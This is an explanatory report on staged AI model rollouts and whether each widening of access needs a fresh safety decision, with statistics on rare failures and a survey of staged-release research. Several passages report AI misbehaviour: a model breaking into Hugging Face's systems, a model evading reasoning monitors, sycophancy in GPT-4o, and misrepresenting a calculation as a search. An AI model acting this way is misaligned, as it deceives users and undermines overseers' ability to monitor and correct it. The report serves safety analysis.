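# Staged AI Releases: Does Each Expansion of Access Need Its Own Safety Decision?

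## The steps of a rollout and the decision that safeguards are adequate

AI developers often release a new model in steps, which is called a staged rollout. A company may give the model first to a few partner organisations, then to paying customers, then to anyone who opens an account. Or it may start with one product or one country and add others later. Each step that widens access is an access expansion. A limited preview is a step in which the first outside users are a small, chosen group. General availability is the point at which any customer in a served market can use the model. Some developers also run trusted access schemes, which give the model only to vetted users, often with weaker restrictions on what it will do for them.

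Before a release, developers of the most capable models also judge whether the model's protections are adequate. These include filters that block dangerous requests, account monitoring, customer vetting and security against theft. The judgment applies to a particular model and a particular group of users, and a staged rollout repeatedly changes who has access. Protections that were adequate when fifty security researchers had access may or may not be adequate for fifty million people.

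OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates most parts of a staged release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the highest danger level the company recognises for cyberattacks, and that it believed its safeguards were sufficient for release. Access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities would be narrower than access to the rest of the model, starting with a small group of testers and then extending to Daybreak Blue, an access scheme for defensive security work. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September.

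### Frameworks, thresholds and who decides

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks began as voluntary, and lawmakers then built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists such laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so the exact wording of a company's policy can matter in law.

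The wording of these policies also changes. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, as current on 2 December. Astra had come close to the top cyber level in OpenAI's framework, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the framework after these events. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI still applied the existing framework's definitions to Astra.

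Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar first threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if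 it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

A safeguards determination is a developer's recorded judgment that the protections around a model are adequate for a proposed use or release. To decide whether the model is safe to offer, the developer has to consider the model, the protections and the use together, whereas deciding whether it has crossed a threshold involves only the model.

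OpenAI covers what a model can do in a Capabilities Report and the safeguards for a given deployment in a separate Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report sets out the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, evidence of how well those protections work, an estimate of the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. A panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

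The arguments OpenAI accepts as possible grounds for finding safeguards adequate already rest on assumptions about access. A developer might argue that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it (known as jailbreaking), that monitoring will stop malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people who have access will not misuse the model. The last argument covers only people the developer has reason to trust, and the monitoring argument depends on how much activity the monitors have to watch.

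Google DeepMind and Anthropic arrange the decision differently. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before external deployment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the decision if the case rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Outsiders may test the models or comment on the reasoning, but at all three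 companies the people who decide work for the developer or sit on its governing bodies.

The public usually sees the system card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued on the day of Astra's release, summarises one. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risks of all its publicly deployed models together and appear every three to six months rather than with each new model.

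A system card is evidence of a determination, not the determination itself. OpenAI undertakes to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally, and to publish its results for "major deployments". A company could therefore review its safeguards before giving a new group of customers access and publish nothing about it. If no new card appears at some step, the company may still have made a decision there, but outsiders cannot check.

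### What a step can change

"Wider access" covers at least five different changes, and a developer can make any one of them while holding the others still.

The simplest step in a rollout is to give more people access. For example, a company that has let 5,000 people from a waiting list use a chatbot might admit the next 50,000, with the same product and rules.

The kind of user can change even if the number of users barely does, as when a homework assistant that teachers have been trying out opens to their pupils. In most rollouts the first users are the developer's own staff, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as intended and can block it even from internal use.

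A rollout can also expand access by changing the interface and the tools that come with it. In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, a person types messages and reads the replies. Through an API, or application programming interface, other companies' software sends requests to the model automatically and in bulk. An agent is a model set to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, an email assistant that used to draft replies for its owner to send might now send them itself. Fine-tuning goes further by letting customers train the model on their own examples. Releasing the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its responses, goes furthest. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use.

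The same safeguard can work differently across interfaces. If the monitor that checks Astra for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. On the API, the task stops.

A developer can change restrictions without changing the users or the product. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss lethal doses with a pharmacist might answer her once her employer registers for a professional account. Anthropic (2026), in its published policy history, records an October 2024 plan to apply standard safeguards to the general public and allow adjustments for partners that passed a check on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. A developer can also loosen restrictions for everyone at once. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in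 the long run, and planned to keep adjusting them. Relaxing a filter in a later update would widen access for existing users.

Last, a developer can change where it offers the model. If an app already sold in Canada launches in Brazil, the model and the price may be identical, but most of the new users write in Portuguese and Brazilian law applies.

Real steps usually combine these changes. When access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities expands from a few testers to Daybreak Blue, more people can use them, and those people are probably a more varied group. For a Daybreak user who already had ordinary access to Astra, only the restrictions change.

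### Wider access and a changed model

All five changes can happen without any change to the model's weights. Releasing a new model is different because the developer can no longer assume that its old test results hold. OpenAI's comparisons of Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how much two successive models can differ. On one set of jailbreak tests for forbidden cyber help, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. But Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI also reported that Astra could sometimes evade those monitors under adversarial testing. A safeguard that worked on the old model may therefore work less well on the new one, even if the same people are using it.

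Modified models are an intermediate case. A developer may fine-tune a model, distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or quantize it (store its weights at lower precision so that it takes less computing power to run). If the original model was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily asks for no further safety measures for the modified version unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly.

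The distinction between widening access and changing the model is useful but not perfectly clean. Keeping the weights the same does not guarantee the same abilities in practice, because a model with a browser and a command line can do things it could not do in a chat window. Offering fine-tuning widens access specifically so that customers can make modified models. People also keep finding better ways to get work out of a model, so OpenAI treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model may turn out to do in use.

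A single launch can change both the model and who has access to it. Suppose a developer runs a limited preview for three months, retrains the model based on what it learned, and releases the retrained version to everyone under the same name. Customers see only the end of the preview. If the developer then says that it assessed the model before the preview, that assessment covered neither the weights nor the users of the public release. The releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which began with selected partners, require the same care about which version went to whom.

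A company announcement may also cover only some steps of a rollout. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused what Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, calls "the general release of new advanced artificial intelligence models". Taken literally, that wording covers neither a limited preview of a new model nor wider access to an existing one.

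### The question

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks clearly call for a judgment of the safeguards before a new model that crosses a capability threshold goes to outside users. When access grows after that judgment but the weights stay the same, it is harder to tell at which steps the developer must make the judgment, confirm it, or make it again.

The three verbs describe different amounts of work. Making a determination means working through the threats, protections, tests and remaining risk for the first time, then deciding whether the safeguards are adequate. Confirming one means checking that the assumptions behind an earlier finding still hold for the next group of users or the next product, and recording that they do. OpenAI expects many safeguards to carry over from one deployment to another, so that most deployments would need little new testing. Making a determination again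 means reopening the decision, with new evidence where the old evidence no longer applies and a real possibility of finding the safeguards inadequate.

"Must" can also mean different things. A company's own framework may require a decision at a step where the law does not, or the reverse, and making a decision may be prudent even when neither requires it.

A developer might plan to give a model to ten partners in March, to paying customers in May and to everyone in July. There are three possible answers to the question of whether each expansion of access needs its own safety decision.

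The developer could decide only once whether the model's safeguards are adequate and treat the other steps of the rollout as business decisions. It would still have to choose whether to make that decision before the partners get the model in March or before the public gets it in July.

It could decide at every step and record three determinations, although those in May and July might be short confirmations of the March one.

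Or it could make a single decision before March, called an advance determination, that covers the whole planned series and sets conditions for each step. Paying customers might get the model in May only if the filters have held up against outside testers and the partners have reported no serious misuse. The plan would also list reassessment triggers, which are conditions that require a review of the original determination, such as a new jailbreak that works reliably or a decision to add a tool that was not in the plan.

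Under any of the three answers, an emergency can reopen the decision that safeguards are adequate. OpenAI, for example, commits to reviewing its safeguards whenever it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. The answers differ on what the developer must do when nothing has gone wrong and the only change is that more people, or different people, are about to get access to the model.

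## How risk changes when more people use the same model

Suppose a developer gives ten partners a model in March and releases the same model to everyone in July. Even if each conversation is as safe as before, there will be more failures because there will be far more conversations. The chance of a failure in each conversation can also change if the new users ask for different things or the new product has tools that the partners never had. The developer can estimate the effect of extra volume fairly well from the record of the preview, but can learn much less from it about the effects of new users and tools.

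### What a clean preview shows

Take one kind of failure, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, and let p be the chance that any one conversation contains it. If the conversations are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

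1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a failure, a hundred conversations have about a 1% chance of containing at least one, 10,000 have a 63% chance, and a million are practically certain to. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even if the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million, a model that receives a million queries a day will give about one harmful answer a day.

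At the end of a preview, the developer has counted the failures and wants to estimate p, the probability of a failure in any one conversation. If it found none in n conversations, it can calculate an upper limit on p with 95% confidence by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is the failure rate at which n conversations would all be free of failures only 5% of the time. For small p it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to the exact figures in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials without a failure put the limit at 10%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%.

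After 10,000 preview conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003 per conversation. If the public then holds 10 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure, equal to three full days of public traffic.

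The table applies the same formula to two sizes of preview.

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 conversations are all clean | Chance that 100,000 are all clean | Expected failures a day at 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | under 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 90% | 10 |

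Real previews usually give weaker evidence than these figures suggest. For one thing, testers come back with similar requests, so their conversations aren't independent. Kaur corrects for a similar problem in safety benchmarks, where many prompts come from the same template, by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of related prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 400 testers hold 25 conversations each and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 10,000 conversations are worth roughly 2,900. The limit on p rises to about 0.001, which would allow 10,000 failures a day. (The correction is approximate, but correlation of this kind always makes a clean result less informative.)

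A lack of reported failures is also weak evidence of safety unless someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a claim of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The developer may not know which failures to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session. Their upper limit on that chance stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough, which an ordinary limit calculated for a fixed number of trials doesn't allow. They tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions. With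 accurate labels for every failure, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

When failures are rare, finding one in a small preview is much stronger evidence than finding none. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, after a test of 520 prompts. A single harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence about which rate is right as a clean result. When harm is more common, at a rate of about one in 100, a clean result is the stronger evidence.

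### What staging saves

Releasing a model to a small group first can be useful even when finding no failures in that group is only weak evidence of safety. If a failure occurs, fewer people encounter it while the developer works on a fix.

Suppose a failure happens in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the developer notices it after five cases and then needs two days to fix it. In a stage with 100,000 conversations a day, the failure would happen about once a day. The developer would notice it after about five days, and two more cases would occur before the fix, for a total of about 7. If the developer had instead released the model to everyone at once, with 10 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. The developer would notice it within about 72 minutes, but another 200 cases would occur before the fix, for a total of about 205.

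The five failures before detection are the same in both cases. The whole saving comes from the response lag, when failures continue at a rate that depends on traffic. If k is the number of cases needed for detection, v the number of conversations a day and L the response time in days, the expected total is

k + pvL.

If the developer could respond in two hours, the full release would have about 13 failures and the small stage about 5. If it could respond instantly, both would have 5, and staging would prevent no failures. Staging therefore helps most when a fix is slow or impossible. For example, a developer can't recall copies of a model's weights after releasing them, so there may never be a complete fix.

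The stage also has to last long enough. If the developer widens access after two days, the chance that five cases have already occurred is only about 5%. After two weeks, it is over 99%. A failure a hundred times rarer, at one in 10 million, would take about 500 days to produce five cases in the small stage, so the developer would almost certainly discover it after the full release. If a single case could be catastrophic, waiting for five is not safe. Li and colleagues note that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

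OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example of late detection. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results generally looked good in both automated tests and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' responses were positive.

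The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's update changed the model as well as expanding access, but the step from a small test to general use failed in a way that could also happen with an unchanged model. The rollout took about a day and OpenAI needed about two more to recognise the problem, so everyone had the update before the evidence was clear. A slower rollout would probably have affected fewer people. A larger A/B test of the same kind might not have helped, because such tests measure whether people like the model, and people often like flattery. Sycophantic replies may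 have appeared many times in the small test without anyone counting them. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy at the time, but later promised to add one and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

### Forecasting failures at full scale

A simple count of failures doesn't show how likely each query was to cause one. Language models' answers are partly random, so a question that got a safe answer once might get a dangerous one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that the model's answer to each test query would show some unwanted behaviour. They used these probabilities to predict failures at scales larger than their tests. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query.

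Most of the danger comes from the few queries most likely to produce harmful output, so the researchers studied how the highest values of that probability, p, grow with the number of queries. The worst query in 1,000 is usually worse than the worst in 100. When they plotted −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of queries, the highest values often fell close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to estimate p for the worst query in a much larger deployment.

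For the misuse experiments, a language model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers measured how several versions of Claude responded. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts matter most because they give a developer false confidence.

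This is useful evidence for an expansion that only adds more users of the same kind, although a factor of ten is a large margin of error. At 10 million queries a day, 90,000 queries arrive in about 13 minutes. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at much larger scales but lacked the resources to check. They also assumed that the test queries came from the same mix as later ones and that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model's responses. Expanding access to a different kind of user may make both assumptions false.

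Newer methods measure rare failures with less computation. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct mathematically for the alteration. Their estimates match those from ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not alter the model but use more of their computation on partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. All these methods need a set of queries or a description of what users will send, which the developer has to get from another source.

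Past conversations are one source of evidence about how a new model will behave after release. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and measured how often the newer model misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

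Very rare failures are still a problem for this approach. When the researchers tested whether GPT-5.4 would show any new kind of misbehaviour, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003% of conversations. A behaviour just under that threshold could occur about 300 times in a day of 10 million conversations. They also warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance of it appearing is about 10%.

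### Misuse and the most dangerous user

The rule of three does not work for deliberate misuse. It assumes that preview conversations are a random sample of later ones, but a developer usually chooses preview users because it trusts them. If none of them asked for help with a weapon in 10,000 conversations, the preview did not test how the model handles such requests, so n is zero for that kind of misuse and the rule gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

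Kaur describes two sets of prompts, with one type of request almost absent from the first and very common in the second. If a model gives harmful answers only to that type of request, testing may find no failures in the first set and many in the second. A clean result on one population therefore puts no upper limit on harm in another unless the developer has some reason to think the two are alike. Outsiders have little data to check whether they are, because as far as Kaur knows, there is no large public collection of real attack traffic.

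The number of ordinary failures depends on what happens in the average conversation, but the risk from misuse depends heavily on the most dangerous person with access. Suppose that one person in a million both wants to use the model for a serious attack and has the skill to get past its safeguards. A random group of 5,000 users would have about a 0.5% chance of including such a person, while a group of 50 million would include about 50. Vetting should lower the risk in the smaller group further, so a good record there is partly evidence that the vetting worked. Restricted access is therefore itself a safeguard, and the developer gives it up when it opens the model to everyone.

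Attackers can also send the same request many times. Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

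A safeguard that depends on noticing repeated attempts can weaken as the number of users grows, even if the model refuses dangerous requests as often as before. A commercial service could probably spot one customer who sent the same dangerous request 10,000 times, but it would have more trouble spotting 10,000 customers who each sent it once.

To learn about misuse during a preview, a developer can hire people to attack the model. In Kaur's invented example, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark with a harm rate of one in 1,000. But a failed campaign is no evidence of safety if it would also have failed against an unsafe model, so the developer has to measure how often it succeeds against a model known to have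 the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories often have such models but almost never report the results of these tests.

### New tools and new audiences

Some harms can't happen in the first stage. A model in a chat window can't delete a customer's files, so a million chats without incident provide no evidence of how often it will delete the wrong files once it has a command line.

A test may fail to reproduce the conditions in which a tool causes trouble, even when the tool is already in use. Williams and colleagues made their largest error in forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour on what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. If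 the environment had matched, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, even though the test conversations came from users of an earlier model.

That suggests a developer should worry more about a new tool or interface than about a modest change in what ordinary users ask. But the evidence comes from successive groups of ChatGPT users, who were probably quite similar. The researchers excluded business customers and API traffic, and they warn against applying the results to a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during a single deployment than between one model and its successor, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models at the time, which may explain some of the variation.

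Opening a model to a new audience can create new harms even if the model gets no new tools. Suppose a company tests a fitness chatbot with adults and then opens it to children. A strict diet that is reasonable for an overweight adult could be dangerous for a 12-year-old. Reviewers could have read every conversation in the adult preview, correctly found nothing wrong, and still missed this risk.

Drug researchers have a similar problem. Hammad, Davis and Afsar explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) that people who volunteer for a study may be more health-conscious or more seriously ill than the general population. A drug's harms can also vary with age, sex or other medicines the person takes, so the average risk can hide a much higher risk in one group.

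The same thing can happen with a chatbot's failure rate. Suppose harm occurs in one in 100,000 conversations with adults and one in 1,000 with children, and children account for 2% of conversations after the expansion. The overall rate would be only about 3 in 100,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that would mean about 300 harmful conversations a day, roughly 200 of them with children. A developer that tracked only the overall rate could easily miss that most of the harm occurred in conversations with children.

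New users also phrase their requests differently. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording wasn't an attempt to trick the model. Tests based on how adult professionals write may therefore be a poor guide to the answers schoolchildren will get.

Developers can't list all such problems in advance, so it makes sense to try a new kind of use with a small group even if the model has a good record in other uses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor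 that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable by itself. Then it restored limited access.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way. This is the company's own account, and it covers a short period with a limited group of users.

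It is easy to overestimate how much a clean record shows when a model works on long tasks. One task can last for days and include hundreds of actions, but those actions depend on each other, so they aren't hundreds of independent trials. If the developer counts each task as one trial, 100 tasks without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

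## What research on staged release recommends

A developer that widens access to a model in steps has to decide what the steps are, what to do between them, who can approve the next one, and on what evidence. Researchers have written about this since 2019. Most recommend gradual release, but few say what evidence should be enough to justify the next step.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in what it called a "staged release". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. It released the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February 2019. A version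 with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI used the nine months to look for problems. In May it published samples of text from all four versions, so that others could build tools to detect such text before the larger versions came out. It also gave four research partners access under legal agreements or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for biases, and a group at the University of Texas tested whether detectors still worked on text from a fine-tuned model.

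Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The people they found talking about misusing GPT-2 seemed to have little technical skill, and only a few had explicit plans. The staff acknowledged that this monitoring could easily miss skilled groups, such as hackers working for a government.

OpenAI itself decided when to move to the next stage. It had found little evidence of misuse and many useful applications, and its partners' research added to its confidence. Students elsewhere had also reproduced GPT-2, so holding back the largest version would not have kept the technology from determined people. These were reasons for going ahead, but OpenAI had not set them as a test in advance. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that real cases of misuse would affect the timing of releases, but they did not specify how many cases, or how serious, would stop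 a release.

GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for widening access to one model, because OpenAI released a larger model at each stage and let anyone download it. Even a rule of one safety decision per model would have required four decisions for GPT-2's four models.

A lack of observed misuse at one stage was also weak evidence about the next. A spammer who found the smallest version too clumsy to be useful would have left no trace, and might have come back for the largest. The partnerships are a closer precedent for today's limited previews, because the partners worked with large versions that OpenAI had not yet published.

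Today a developer usually keeps the model's weights and changes who can use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a comparison of how much developers disclose, lists the typical stages as internal use, trusted outside testers, A/B tests, certain products and countries, and finally general availability. Seven developers disclosed their release stages.

### Access that a developer can take back

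OpenAI could not recall a version of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers should let people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them a copy. The developer then controls who uses the model and for what. For example, it could vet customers and turn away those who plan to use the model to diagnose illnesses. The developer also has to stop users from altering or copying the model to get around the rules.

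Shevlane doubts that developers can make a model safe by publishing only part of it. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They released the model without the code needed to produce text from it. This left people who respected the omission unable to use the chatbot at all, but it did not limit anyone who found substitute code online.

The developer of a hosted service can withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful, so a mistake at an early step does less damage. But the developer still needs a basis for deciding when to take each step. Shevlane leaves open who should decide, and suggests that developers could hand decisions about access to outsiders or that governments could regulate those decisions.

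*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders release methods from fully closed to fully open. Between the extremes are staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights. Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it is a change over time that may pass through several of the other methods, which describe what people can do with a system at a given moment. Solaiman wants developers to use the time between stages to watch for malicious users and study possible harms.

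In 2022, Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It offered the model first as a hosted service and intended to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman concludes that a staged release needs protection against leaks. A developer that plans to use the hosted stage to judge whether the weights are safe to publish should first make sure it can keep them secret until it has decided.

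Stages have no standard length. Solaiman thinks substantial research on how a system affects people takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The time outside evaluators get is at the short end of that range. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days for their work, and according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), no leading company appears to have given them more.

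### Who approves the next step

A developer that picks its own early testers may favour people likely to praise the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommends outside audits during a staged release and a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. The board would also bring in people from more disciplines and parts of society. However, the proposal doesn't give the board power to decide whether the release continues.

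*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar worry about favoured auditors and suggests that governments consider making audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models. It also recommends a trial stage before a developer publishes a model's weights, to learn how people would misuse and modify the model. The developer could then be more comfortable publishing the weights if its other tests and risk assessments had found no significant problems.

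Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and civil society organizations, leaves the decision with the developer in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). It asks developers to set up bodies such as safety boards or ethics reviews to work out how to stage a rollout and when not to release a model at all. It also asks them to try their most advanced models in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment, and to change their plans based on what they learn. Partnership on AI describes this practice as "emerging and less-explored".

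The guidance also calls for a new round of governance when an update significantly expands what a released model can do. This provision doesn't apply when an unchanged model gets more users. However, Partnership on AI has separate checklists for restricted and open releases, and it places more demands on widely available ones.

A few researchers go further and give a condition for the next step. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes staged release as publishing a smaller model first and larger ones only if no meaningful cases of misuse appear. A board could apply this condition at every step, but it would have to decide which cases were meaningful and, like OpenAI with GPT-2, it could miss misuse by skilled groups.

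*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue of safety measures that includes two kinds of staged release. In the first, a developer offers a model through an API and later publishes the weights if confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk, meaning risk to society at large. In the second, the developer gives a small group access to a hosted model and gradually adds more users. Starting small gives the developer time to spot problems and makes the system easier to update or shut down. The catalogue gives no condition for adding the next group, partly because Gipiškis and colleagues describe what each measure is and deliberately leave it to the writers of standards to decide when to use it.

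### A decision for each kind of access

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, come closest to asking for a decision at every step. They found that developers' choices about access were ad hoc, opaque and based on little evidence. For example, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

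Their remedy is a written access policy that includes a grid. The rows are groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are kinds of access: a chat interface, an API for sending requests, an API for fine-tuning, and the weights. The developer rates each of the 16 combinations by whether the evidence shows it would be safe and beneficial, suggests the harm might outweigh the benefits, or is inconclusive.

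A rollout is then a path through the grid. A developer might start by giving auditors a chat interface, then open it to the public, and later let researchers fine-tune the model. Each step reaches a new combination of users and access that needs its own rating. Under the proposed policy, the developer would commit in advance not to offer any kind of access without a clear safety case. It would also state when it would extend or withdraw access, how strong the evidence has to be, and who is accountable for the decision. If the evidence is unclear, the developer could first watch how a group uses the model through a closely monitored API.

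Some expansions of access would not change the grid's rating. If a company admits another million members of the public to the same chatbot, the combination and its rating stay the same. Kembery and Reed also want developers to review their decisions as uses and technology change. This could cover growth in the number of users, but they don't say how much growth should prompt a review.

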